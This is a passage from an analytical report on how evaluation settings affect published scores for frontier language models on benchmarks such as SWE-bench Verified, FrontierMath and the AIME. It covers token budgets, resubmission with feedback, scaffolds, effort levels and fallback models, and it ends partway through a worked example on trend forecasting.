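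A token budget for a whole run usually counts what the model reads as well as what it writes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a budget of 2 million new tokens plus 20 million cached tokens, which are text the server processed on an earlier turn. On the first turn after it exceeds either limit, the model has to submit its work as it stands. The cached allowance is larger because the model rereads the conversation on every turn, so total use grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 100 turns use about 5 million tokens and 200 turns use about 20 million. Doubling the budget therefore allows about 41% more turns, unless the scaffold shortens the history.

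Finally, evaluators can limit how many answers a model submits in one run. Most benchmarks accept only one.

Longer runs and extra submissions within a run add serial computation, in which each step can build on earlier ones. A model can run a test, find a mistake and change its approach. Parallel computation starts several separate runs and combines their answers or picks one, as majority voting and best-of-n do. A single long run can get stuck on a bad approach, while several short runs may all end before any reaches a solution.

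### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested many of these limits in one setup. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their main experiment used three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026.

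All six used the same simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. They ran at high effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced its earlier turns with a summary. This let a run continue long after it would otherwise have filled the model's context window.

The five main benchmarks were FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). McFadyen and colleagues added earlier data from two hacking benchmarks. In the first, ten models had up to 50 million tokens per run to attempt 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string. In the second, five models had up to 100 million tokens per run to attempt The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

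In the main experiment, each model did five runs of every task under each of two conditions. Without feedback, it received the same message after every submission, "Your answer has been saved". With "oracle" feedback, the message showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The hacking data came only from runs with feedback. A model could submit up to 999 times in a run, but a second model ended the run if it classified three or more submissions in a row as equivalent.

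McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful as soon as any submission was correct. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they used the best submission's score. They compared scores at a typical published budget with scores at a much larger one. The table pools both feedback conditions, and its last column divides the gain in score by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
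|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models, and the ± figures probably show how much each model's gain varied from the average. If so, individual models' gains on FrontierMath ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

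The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems. Six models each attempted every problem ten times, for 720 runs in all, so a gain of 11.7 points means that about 84 runs found a correct answer only after the first million tokens. The problems are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Terminal-Bench's small gain in the fifth column comes from a budget only 37% above the typical one. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The typical budgets for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro are estimates. Published evaluations of these benchmarks limit time or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert those limits into tokens.

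On the capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models were still gaining at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still gaining at 100 million tokens, and the other two had stopped. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably could not get further, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

Many published scores cannot be placed on such a scale because their sources don't report the settings used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of results on these benchmarks, including papers, system cards and leaderboards. They found that 69% didn't report a token limit, 93% didn't report a turn limit, and 46% didn't report the number of submissions per run.

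### What extra submissions add

Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks. This table shows how much a model's score rises when any correct submission in the run counts, instead of only the first.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
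| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

The gains from resubmission overlap with those from larger token budgets, so they cannot be added together. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose about 14 points with resubmission but only 0.3 with tokens beyond the typical budget, because models made most of their useful corrections within three or four submissions, before they had spent 16 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the 11.9-point gain from a larger budget probably comes from extra guesses. Models kept improving there for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short, whereas published scores are normally based on one.

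On Humanity's Last Exam, the same models got about 24% of questions right on their first submission. Allowing them to resubmit raised this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with feedback. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

A score with feedback differs from an ordinary score because the model finds out whether each guess is correct. It can rule out wrong answers, and it stops as soon as it is right, so it never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because an agent could have kept guessing until it found the right option.

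The condition without feedback also depends on the answer key, though less directly. The model isn't told which of its submissions is correct, but the evaluators give it credit if any of them is, much as in pass@k. When they credited only the first or the last submission in a secondary analysis, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models there tended to keep a correct repair once they had found it.

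This kind of feedback is realistic for some work. A programmer can run tests, a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and a hacker knows when a break-in has succeeded. But someone with an open research question usually has no such check. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, which is therefore also one of the benchmarks where it least resembles real use.

### One long run or ten short ones

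McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 60.6% of tasks and the one long run solved 41.7%. The difference was much smaller on Terminal-Bench (72.0% against 65.7%), SWE-Bench Pro (70.1% against 67.3%) and FrontierMath (65.3% against 62.5%). They label the ten-run scores pass@10 and the one-run scores pass@1, but each run could include many submissions, so their pass@1 is not ordinary single-sample accuracy.

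Dividing a token budget among shorter runs helps only if each run has enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget raised the score once the total reached about 219,000 tokens, but the total had to reach about 9 million on FrontierMath and about 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Dividing a smaller budget on either of the last two would have lowered the score.

### Why the effect changes between generations

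Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, this gain rose with release date almost without exception across ten models.

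The evidence is weaker on the other benchmarks. Six models form 15 pairs, and the newer model had the higher rate in 12 of them on each of FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. If release date made no difference, the newer model would still lead in at least 12 pairs on a given benchmark about 7% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the newer model led in about half the pairs.

Ten short parallel runs, by contrast, helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower with ten short runs than with one long run. Newer models also tended to gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, because they solved more tasks on the first attempt.

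A protocol effect measured on an old model can be wrong for a new one. Suppose increasing the token budget tenfold adds 2 points to last year's model's score and 15 to this year's. An evaluator who switches to the larger budget and subtracts 2 points as a correction will still overstate the new model's score under the old budget by 13 points.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve one of those tasks, and reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. For HealthBench, "solved" means scoring above the median.

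| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 points | no clear change | +60.5 points |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | +48.8 points | −75% | +21.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 points | −33% | +14.6 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 points | no clear change | +22.3 points |
| HealthBench | +9.7 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | −19% | +10.2 points |

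Reach rose on every benchmark and reliability rose on all but HealthBench, but token savings were less consistent. A model that can solve harder tasks may need more tokens for them, which would hide some of the improvement in efficiency. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only tasks that every model could solve, newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks. Greater reach helps explain why a small fixed budget can understate progress, since the tasks that only newer models can solve tend to be harder.

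### METR's token limits for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The same question came up publicly in 2025 over a widely followed trend line from the research group METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On April 16, 2025, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out less than two months before. The o3 result was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin.

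In the online discussion that followed, one reader noticed that the two OpenAI models seemed to have had a limit of 16 million tokens on HCAST, METR's main set of tasks, while Claude had only 2 million. The reader asked how Claude would do with a higher limit, in case the improvement came from the change in limits, but suggested that the difference might not matter if Claude normally submitted its answer long before reaching 2 million.

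A METR employee replied that the group had set the 2-million-token limit high enough not to hold models back. Earlier tests had suggested that agents stopped improving well before that limit, so the employee mostly did not expect a larger budget to make a meaningful difference, but added that the choice was "possibly outdated by now" and that a colleague was looking into it. METR had retested Claude on its updated tasks, but the employee did not mention a test with 16 million tokens.

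The reply is plausible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it fits the later finding that older models stop improving sooner on FrontierMath. But nobody outside METR could check it without paired scores, or at least the share of Claude's runs that reached the limit. After testing GPT-5 later that year, METR's evaluators thought the model could have benefited from a larger token budget, so a limit that makes no difference to one model may hold back another released a few months later.

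### How far scaffolds move a score

Agents depend on their scaffold for every action, so a poor one can make a capable model fail. SWE-agent, a scaffold used on SWE-bench Verified, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time, checks its edits for errors and provides a search tool. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares three models' scores on this benchmark under different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, which came from SWE-agent, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless.

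The gap of almost 25 points for the DeepSeek model is the largest of the three, but two organizations produced the scores, and their other settings may have differed. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools correctly, which made the whole run fail. They also point out that some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one, so part of a scaffold's effect can come from best-of-n selection.

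Newer models are also sensitive to scaffolds. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to The Decoder, the comparison covered three scaffolds, and scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. Epoch AI later upgraded its own scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026.

The programming interface that connects a scaffold to a model can also affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a 23-point gap on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

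No single correction would remove these effects, because a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can use websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use and GPT-5 with SeeAct were within two points of each other in accuracy, but the Claude run cost $1,577 and the GPT-5 run cost $171. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

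### When the settings make little difference

Epoch AI saw a six-point spread in GPQA Diamond scores across prompts and temperatures, but the spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Scores from AI companies also matched those from independent evaluators. At a score near 77%, a single run on 198 questions has a standard deviation of up to 3 points from chance alone. Large effects are therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

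Kapoor and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that more reasoning does not always help. They compared no reasoning with high effort for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and low with high effort for o4-mini. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In their abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If six were ties and the other 30 split evenly between higher and lower accuracy, the count would still be 21, so the result is consistent with effort having no effect on average and is only weak evidence that reasoning does harm. The high setting for the Claude models was also only a quarter of the 16,000 tokens per call that McFadyen and colleagues allowed.

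Tests on newer models more often show a benefit. In *CLASHarness*, going from low to high effort significantly improved the scores of five of ten models and made no clear difference to four. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse. But across models in the same test, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to score lower. This may be because weaker models reason at length without making progress, so comparing different models is a less reliable way to measure the effect of effort than running one model at two settings.

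*ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of how agents find their way through a set of tools, found a much larger benefit. Higher effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. Each setting had only 20 episodes, but the second increase is far too large to be due to chance. The model's token use hardly changed, so a higher effort setting does not always make a run more expensive.

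A higher score can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort often solved more tasks in total but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

An effort setting can also appear to do nothing because the tasks are too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels, so extra reasoning could not raise its score. On one of the tasks, the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

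## How have the protocols behind published scores changed since 2021?

In 2022, evaluators usually scored a language model on one greedy answer per problem, and Minerva's answers were limited to 512 tokens. By late 2026, OpenAI was publishing the highest score its model reached at any effort level, and some of Anthropic's scores included an older model's answers to problems the new model refused.

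The table shows these changes for several benchmarks. Some alter the expected score, which is the average over many repetitions of the evaluation. Others, such as averaging over more runs, alter only the noise around it. Where a row gives several scores, they are in the same order as the protocols.

| Date | Benchmark | Model | Protocol | Score | Change from the previous entry | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
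| 2021 | HumanEval | Codex-S | One sample; pass@100 | 37.7%; 77.5% | First entry | – |
| 2022 | GSM8k | PaLM 540B | Greedy | 56.5% | First entry | – |
| 2022 | GSM8k | PaLM 540B | 40 votes | 74.4% | Voting | Expected score |
| 2022 | GSM8k | Minerva 540B | Greedy; 40 votes | 58.8%; 78.5% | None; both kinds of score given | – |
| Sep 2024 | AIME 2024 | o1 | One sample; 64 votes | 74%; 83% | First entry | – |
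| Apr 2025 | AIME 2025 | o3 | No tools; Python; Python and 8 votes | 88.9%; 98.4%; 100% | New questions, Python, fewer votes | Expected score |
| Aug 2025 | AIME 2025 | GPT-5 | No tools; Python | 94.6%; 99.6% | No voting | Expected score |
| Dec 2025 | AIME 2025 | GPT-5.2 | No tools | 100% | No score with Python | Expected score |
| Feb 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, planning tool; same with a selector | 63.7%; 70.3% | First entry | – |
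| May 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 | 500 tasks, reasoning off; same with a selector | 72.5%; 79.4% | 11 tasks restored, planning tool removed | Expected score |
| Aug 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | 477 tasks | 74.9% | OpenAI's setup, 23 tasks left out | Expected score |
| Sep 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 tasks, reasoning on, 10 trials; a selector | 77.2%; 82.0% | Anthropic's setup, reasoning on, longer prompt | Expected score |
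| Nov 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 trials | 76.2% | Google's setup | Expected score |
| Nov 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "High" effort; "xhigh" effort | 76.5%; 77.9% | OpenAI's setup, new effort level | Expected score |
| Nov 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning off, 5 trials | 80.9% | Anthropic's setup | Expected score |
| Feb 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, 25 trials | 80.8% | Reasoning on; more trials | Expected score; noise |
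| Apr 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | Maximum effort, 5 trials | 93.9% | Effort setting; fewer trials | Possibly expected score; noise |
| Jun 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | Maximum effort, 5 trials | 95.0% | Older model answers after a refusal | Expected score |
| Sep 2026 | Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | Best effort level | 59.3% | First entry | – |
| Nov 2026 | Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | Score published with relative cost | 5.2 points higher | Cost comparison added | Neither |

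### Code and school mathematics, 2021 and 2022

Codex made pass@k a common measure for code because tests can automatically check any number of sampled programs. Other fields soon borrowed the notation. Lewkowycz and colleagues contrasted pass@k with majority voting, which they called maj1@k. They took that label from a 2022 paper on AlphaCode, DeepMind's code-writing system.

Developers still publish pass@k for some tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra leads by 32.1 points with one attempt and 30.5 with four, but a chart that used one attempt for Sol and four for Astra would show a lead of 43.3 points.

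In mathematics, the change from greedy decoding to voting happened within months. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who introduced Minerva, described greedy decoding as "the standard method", but the best published GSM8k score at the time already came from voting. PaLM, the general model that Minerva was built on, had scored 74.4% with 40 votes per problem and 56.5% with greedy decoding. Minerva beat the 74.4% record by 4.1 points with voting, but its greedy score was 15.6 points below it.

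Tool use also changed. Earlier models tested on GSM8k had used an external calculator, but Minerva did not. Lewkowycz and colleagues noted this difference and compared Minerva with PaLM results obtained without a calculator.

### OpenAI and the AIME

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it gave three scores on that year's AIME problems. The model averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. OpenAI's charts showed the single-sample score as a solid bar and the gain from voting as a shaded extension.

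The o3 announcement in April 2025 changed the vote size, the questions and the tools. On the 2025 contest, o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% when it could run Python code, a gain of 9.5 points. A vote among eight samples, also with Python, raised the score to 100%. Cutting the vote from 64 samples to eight would normally lower a score slightly, but it could hardly matter with the model so close to 100%. Python had a larger effect.

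For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI dropped the vote and gave scores with and without Python. A footnote warned that results with tools "should not be compared directly" with results from models that had none. The four scores for o3 and GPT-5 show why:

| | No tools | Python | Gain from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 99.6% | 5.0 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 5.7 points | 1.2 points | |

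GPT-5 with Python scores 10.7 points higher than o3 without tools, but GPT-5 without tools scores 3.8 points lower than o3 with Python.

The AIME was nearly useless for comparing leading models by the end of the year. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reports that OpenAI listed GPT-5.1 at 94.0% and GPT-5.2 at 100%, both without tools, while Google listed Gemini 3 Pro at 95.0% without tools and 100% with code execution. OpenAI's main results table for GPT-6 Astra does not include the AIME.

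### SWE-bench Verified across Claude releases

Anthropic changed its protocol for SWE-bench Verified with almost every major release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it ran 489 of the 500 tasks, because the other 11 did not work on its infrastructure. The model had tools for running commands, editing files and writing planning notes.

Anthropic published two main scores for this model, 62.3% and 70.3%. For the higher one, it ran several attempts at each task in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and submitted the one that a scoring model ranked highest, a method called best-of-n. The 70.3% covers only 489 tasks, while the 62.3% is the ordinary score with the 11 missing tasks counted as failures. On the same 489 tasks, the ordinary score was 63.7%, so selection added 6.6 points rather than 8.

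For Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic restored the missing tasks, removed the planning tool and ran the benchmark with reasoning off. Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. With a selector choosing among parallel attempts, they scored 79.4% and 80.2%. For Sonnet 4.5 in September, Anthropic turned reasoning on, averaged ten trials and asked the model to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times. Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, or 82.0% with the selector. Across these four models, using the selector reduced failures by 18% to 27%. Anthropic did not disclose how many parallel attempts it used.

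Opus 4.5 again ran with reasoning off and scored 80.9% over five trials, while Opus 4.6 ran with reasoning on and scored 80.8% over 25. At 80% on 500 tasks, chance variation has a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points for a single run, 0.8 for the average of five runs and 0.4 for the average of 25. Turning reasoning on could also change the expected score. Without scores for both models under the same reasoning setting, readers can't tell whether the newer model was no better at these tasks or whether the effect of reasoning offset a difference between the models.

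*SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark, lists the next score as 93.9%, for Claude Mythos Preview, from five trials at maximum effort. Reducing the trials from 25 to five cannot explain a 13-point rise, but the effort setting might explain some of it.

### OpenAI's 477 tasks and Google's ten trials

Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores on a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 tasks, and for that model it averaged four trials per task. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on this subset in August 2025, two days after Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks, so its score on the full set could have ranged from 71.5%, if it failed the other 23, to 76.1%, if it solved them all. That range includes Claude's 74.5%, so GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points might not hold on the full set.

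Leaving tasks out probably changes scores much less than these limits suggest. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its own runs and calculated that dropping them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. For 11 of the 16, at least one run on that leaderboard had produced a correct solution, so the excluded tasks are not all unusually hard.

Google gave few details of its method for Gemini 2.5, but published a separate methodology document for Gemini 3. The model was run ten times through the public API, with tools for running commands, working with files and submitting the answer. Google's setup resembled Anthropic's, but OpenAI used a different one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a day after Gemini 3. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI reported 76.5% for its model at "high" effort and 77.9% at the new "xhigh" level. Gemini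 3 Pro scored 76.2%, so the new effort level accounted for 1.4 points of OpenAI's 1.7-point lead.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes slowing progress, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Those figures match GPT-5's score on 477 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's score on 500, so the trend appears to combine two protocols.

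OpenAI had better reasons to stop. It audited 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark). For example, some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions. OpenAI considers the flawed problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. All the models OpenAI probed could also reproduce original fixes or details of the problem statements, which means that they had seen some of the material in training.

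These flaws make the later Claude scores hard to interpret. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's system card, gives 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. At 95%, Fable 5 failed 25 tasks, so if Anthropic used the original tests, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have memorised the fixes or become good at guessing what the hidden tests require.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Latent Space pointed out that OpenAI's models were not in the lead on that benchmark. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI's coding table for GPT-6 Astra includes neither benchmark, so anyone who wants to continue either series with OpenAI's later models has to run the tests independently.

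### Refusals, effort levels and cost in 2026

Anthropic introduced a new kind of protocol change in June 2026, when it released two versions of one model, with the same weights, as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable has additional safeguards, and when a safety filter stops it mid-task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

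These scores are close to paired, and the 3.7-point difference between them is an estimate of the safeguards' effect. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable's trials. If Mythos and Fable did equally well on the other trials, the safeguards lowered the success rate on the affected trials by about 18 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models differ by only half a point.

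Other evaluators have handled Fable's refusals differently. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused. For two other benchmarks, it reported Mythos's scores as Fable's, with a footnote. It left Fable out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the model refused most questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Fable 5.2's leaderboard score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. A series of Fable scores could therefore measure the model alone, the product with its fallback model, or performance on only the tasks that Fable did not refuse.

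The effort level also differs between developers. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic ran Fable 5 at maximum effort unless it said otherwise, with default sampling and five trials. The highest setting is not always the best one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was corrected two days after publication to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not "max".

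For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, which raises the expected score in the same way as reporting the best of several runs. If a model's true accuracy on GPQA Diamond were 96% at each of five effort levels, and OpenAI ran each level once, the best of the five scores would average up to 1.6 points above 96%. Averaging more runs at each level would shrink this bias, but OpenAI's general note does not give the number of trials or the effort level behind each score.

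Some of the specific footnotes are more informative. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It notes that Sol's score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that higher score, Astra's success rate is about three times Sol's instead of seven times. On a related benchmark, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for both models, but says this had little impact. It also gave Astra an extra paragraph of instructions on FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a project, and says it did not optimise the instructions for the test.

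OpenAI's November comparisons include cost as well as accuracy. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. The cost figures show that OpenAI did not get its improvement by spending more per task, but they do not make the scores comparable.

The most useful comparison for Gemini 4 comes from Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator that tests every company's models. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59, each at its top effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than both, and Fable 5.2 scores highest.

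Outside evaluators change their protocols too. OpenAI's September table listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. In November, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 and described it as level with GPT-6 Astra, which implies that the older model's score had fallen by about four points. The most likely reason is that the tests in the index changed. Scores in the November list can be compared with each other, but not with September scores.

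### How worrying is this?

The argument for alarm is that readers compare each new score with the last and rarely look up how the developer produced either. On SWE-bench Verified, the protocol changed in some way between each Claude entry in the table and the next. A developer's comparison table can also mix protocols within a single row, because companies often copy scores from rivals' announcements instead of retesting the models. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic did this for Fable 5.

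News coverage can omit the remaining caveats. The Next Web (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of its predecessor, Sol, though the two scores came from different harnesses. According to a Hacker News commenter who called the published comparison extremely misleading, OpenAI had estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the newer harness.

Still, a change of protocol does not always noticeably change the score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific investigations, Vellum reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0% with Anthropic's setup. OpenAI's table lists them at 21.4% and 30.0%. The standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points, so the differences between the two sources could easily be noise. Both differences are also much smaller than the rise to 52.6% for Fable 5.1.

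Epoch AI provides the most systematic evidence that there is little cause for alarm. For one leading model from each of eight developers, it compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the score from its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
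| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting. It concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so the one used for its model came from another evaluator. For the other seven models, the published scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven are higher. This might reflect a slight upward bias, but seven models are too few to tell.

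With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the test could find a significant difference only when a published score was about 4 to 6 points or more from Epoch AI's. The choice of 198 questions would by itself produce standard errors close to these. Because the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, that part of the uncertainty should largely cancel out, and a test that compared answers question by question could have detected smaller differences.

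Epoch AI says that the result may not hold for other benchmarks, which is a reasonable caution because GPQA Diamond needs no scaffold and its multiple-choice answers are easy to grade. Epoch AI found that its SWE-bench Verified scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. It gave the new setup a new version number, reran key models and removed the older scores from its default chart.

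## How do protocol changes create false breaks and hide real ones?

Nobody knows exactly how fast real models have improved, so it helps to start with an invented benchmark where we set the rate of progress in advance.

### A false break

Suppose the log-odds that a single answer is correct start at −2 and rise by a steady 0.5 every year. In years 0 to 2, evaluators score one sample per problem. From year 3, they use majority voting, which adds 0.7 to every model's log-odds. Voting produced similar gains on MATH for the three Minerva model sizes, of 0.73, 0.70 and 0.69.

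The last column of the table shows a forecaster's straight-line fit to the published log-odds for years 0 to 5, extended to year 8 and converted back to percentages.

| Year | One sample throughout | Published score (voting from year 3) | Forecaster's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 55.0% | 48.5% |
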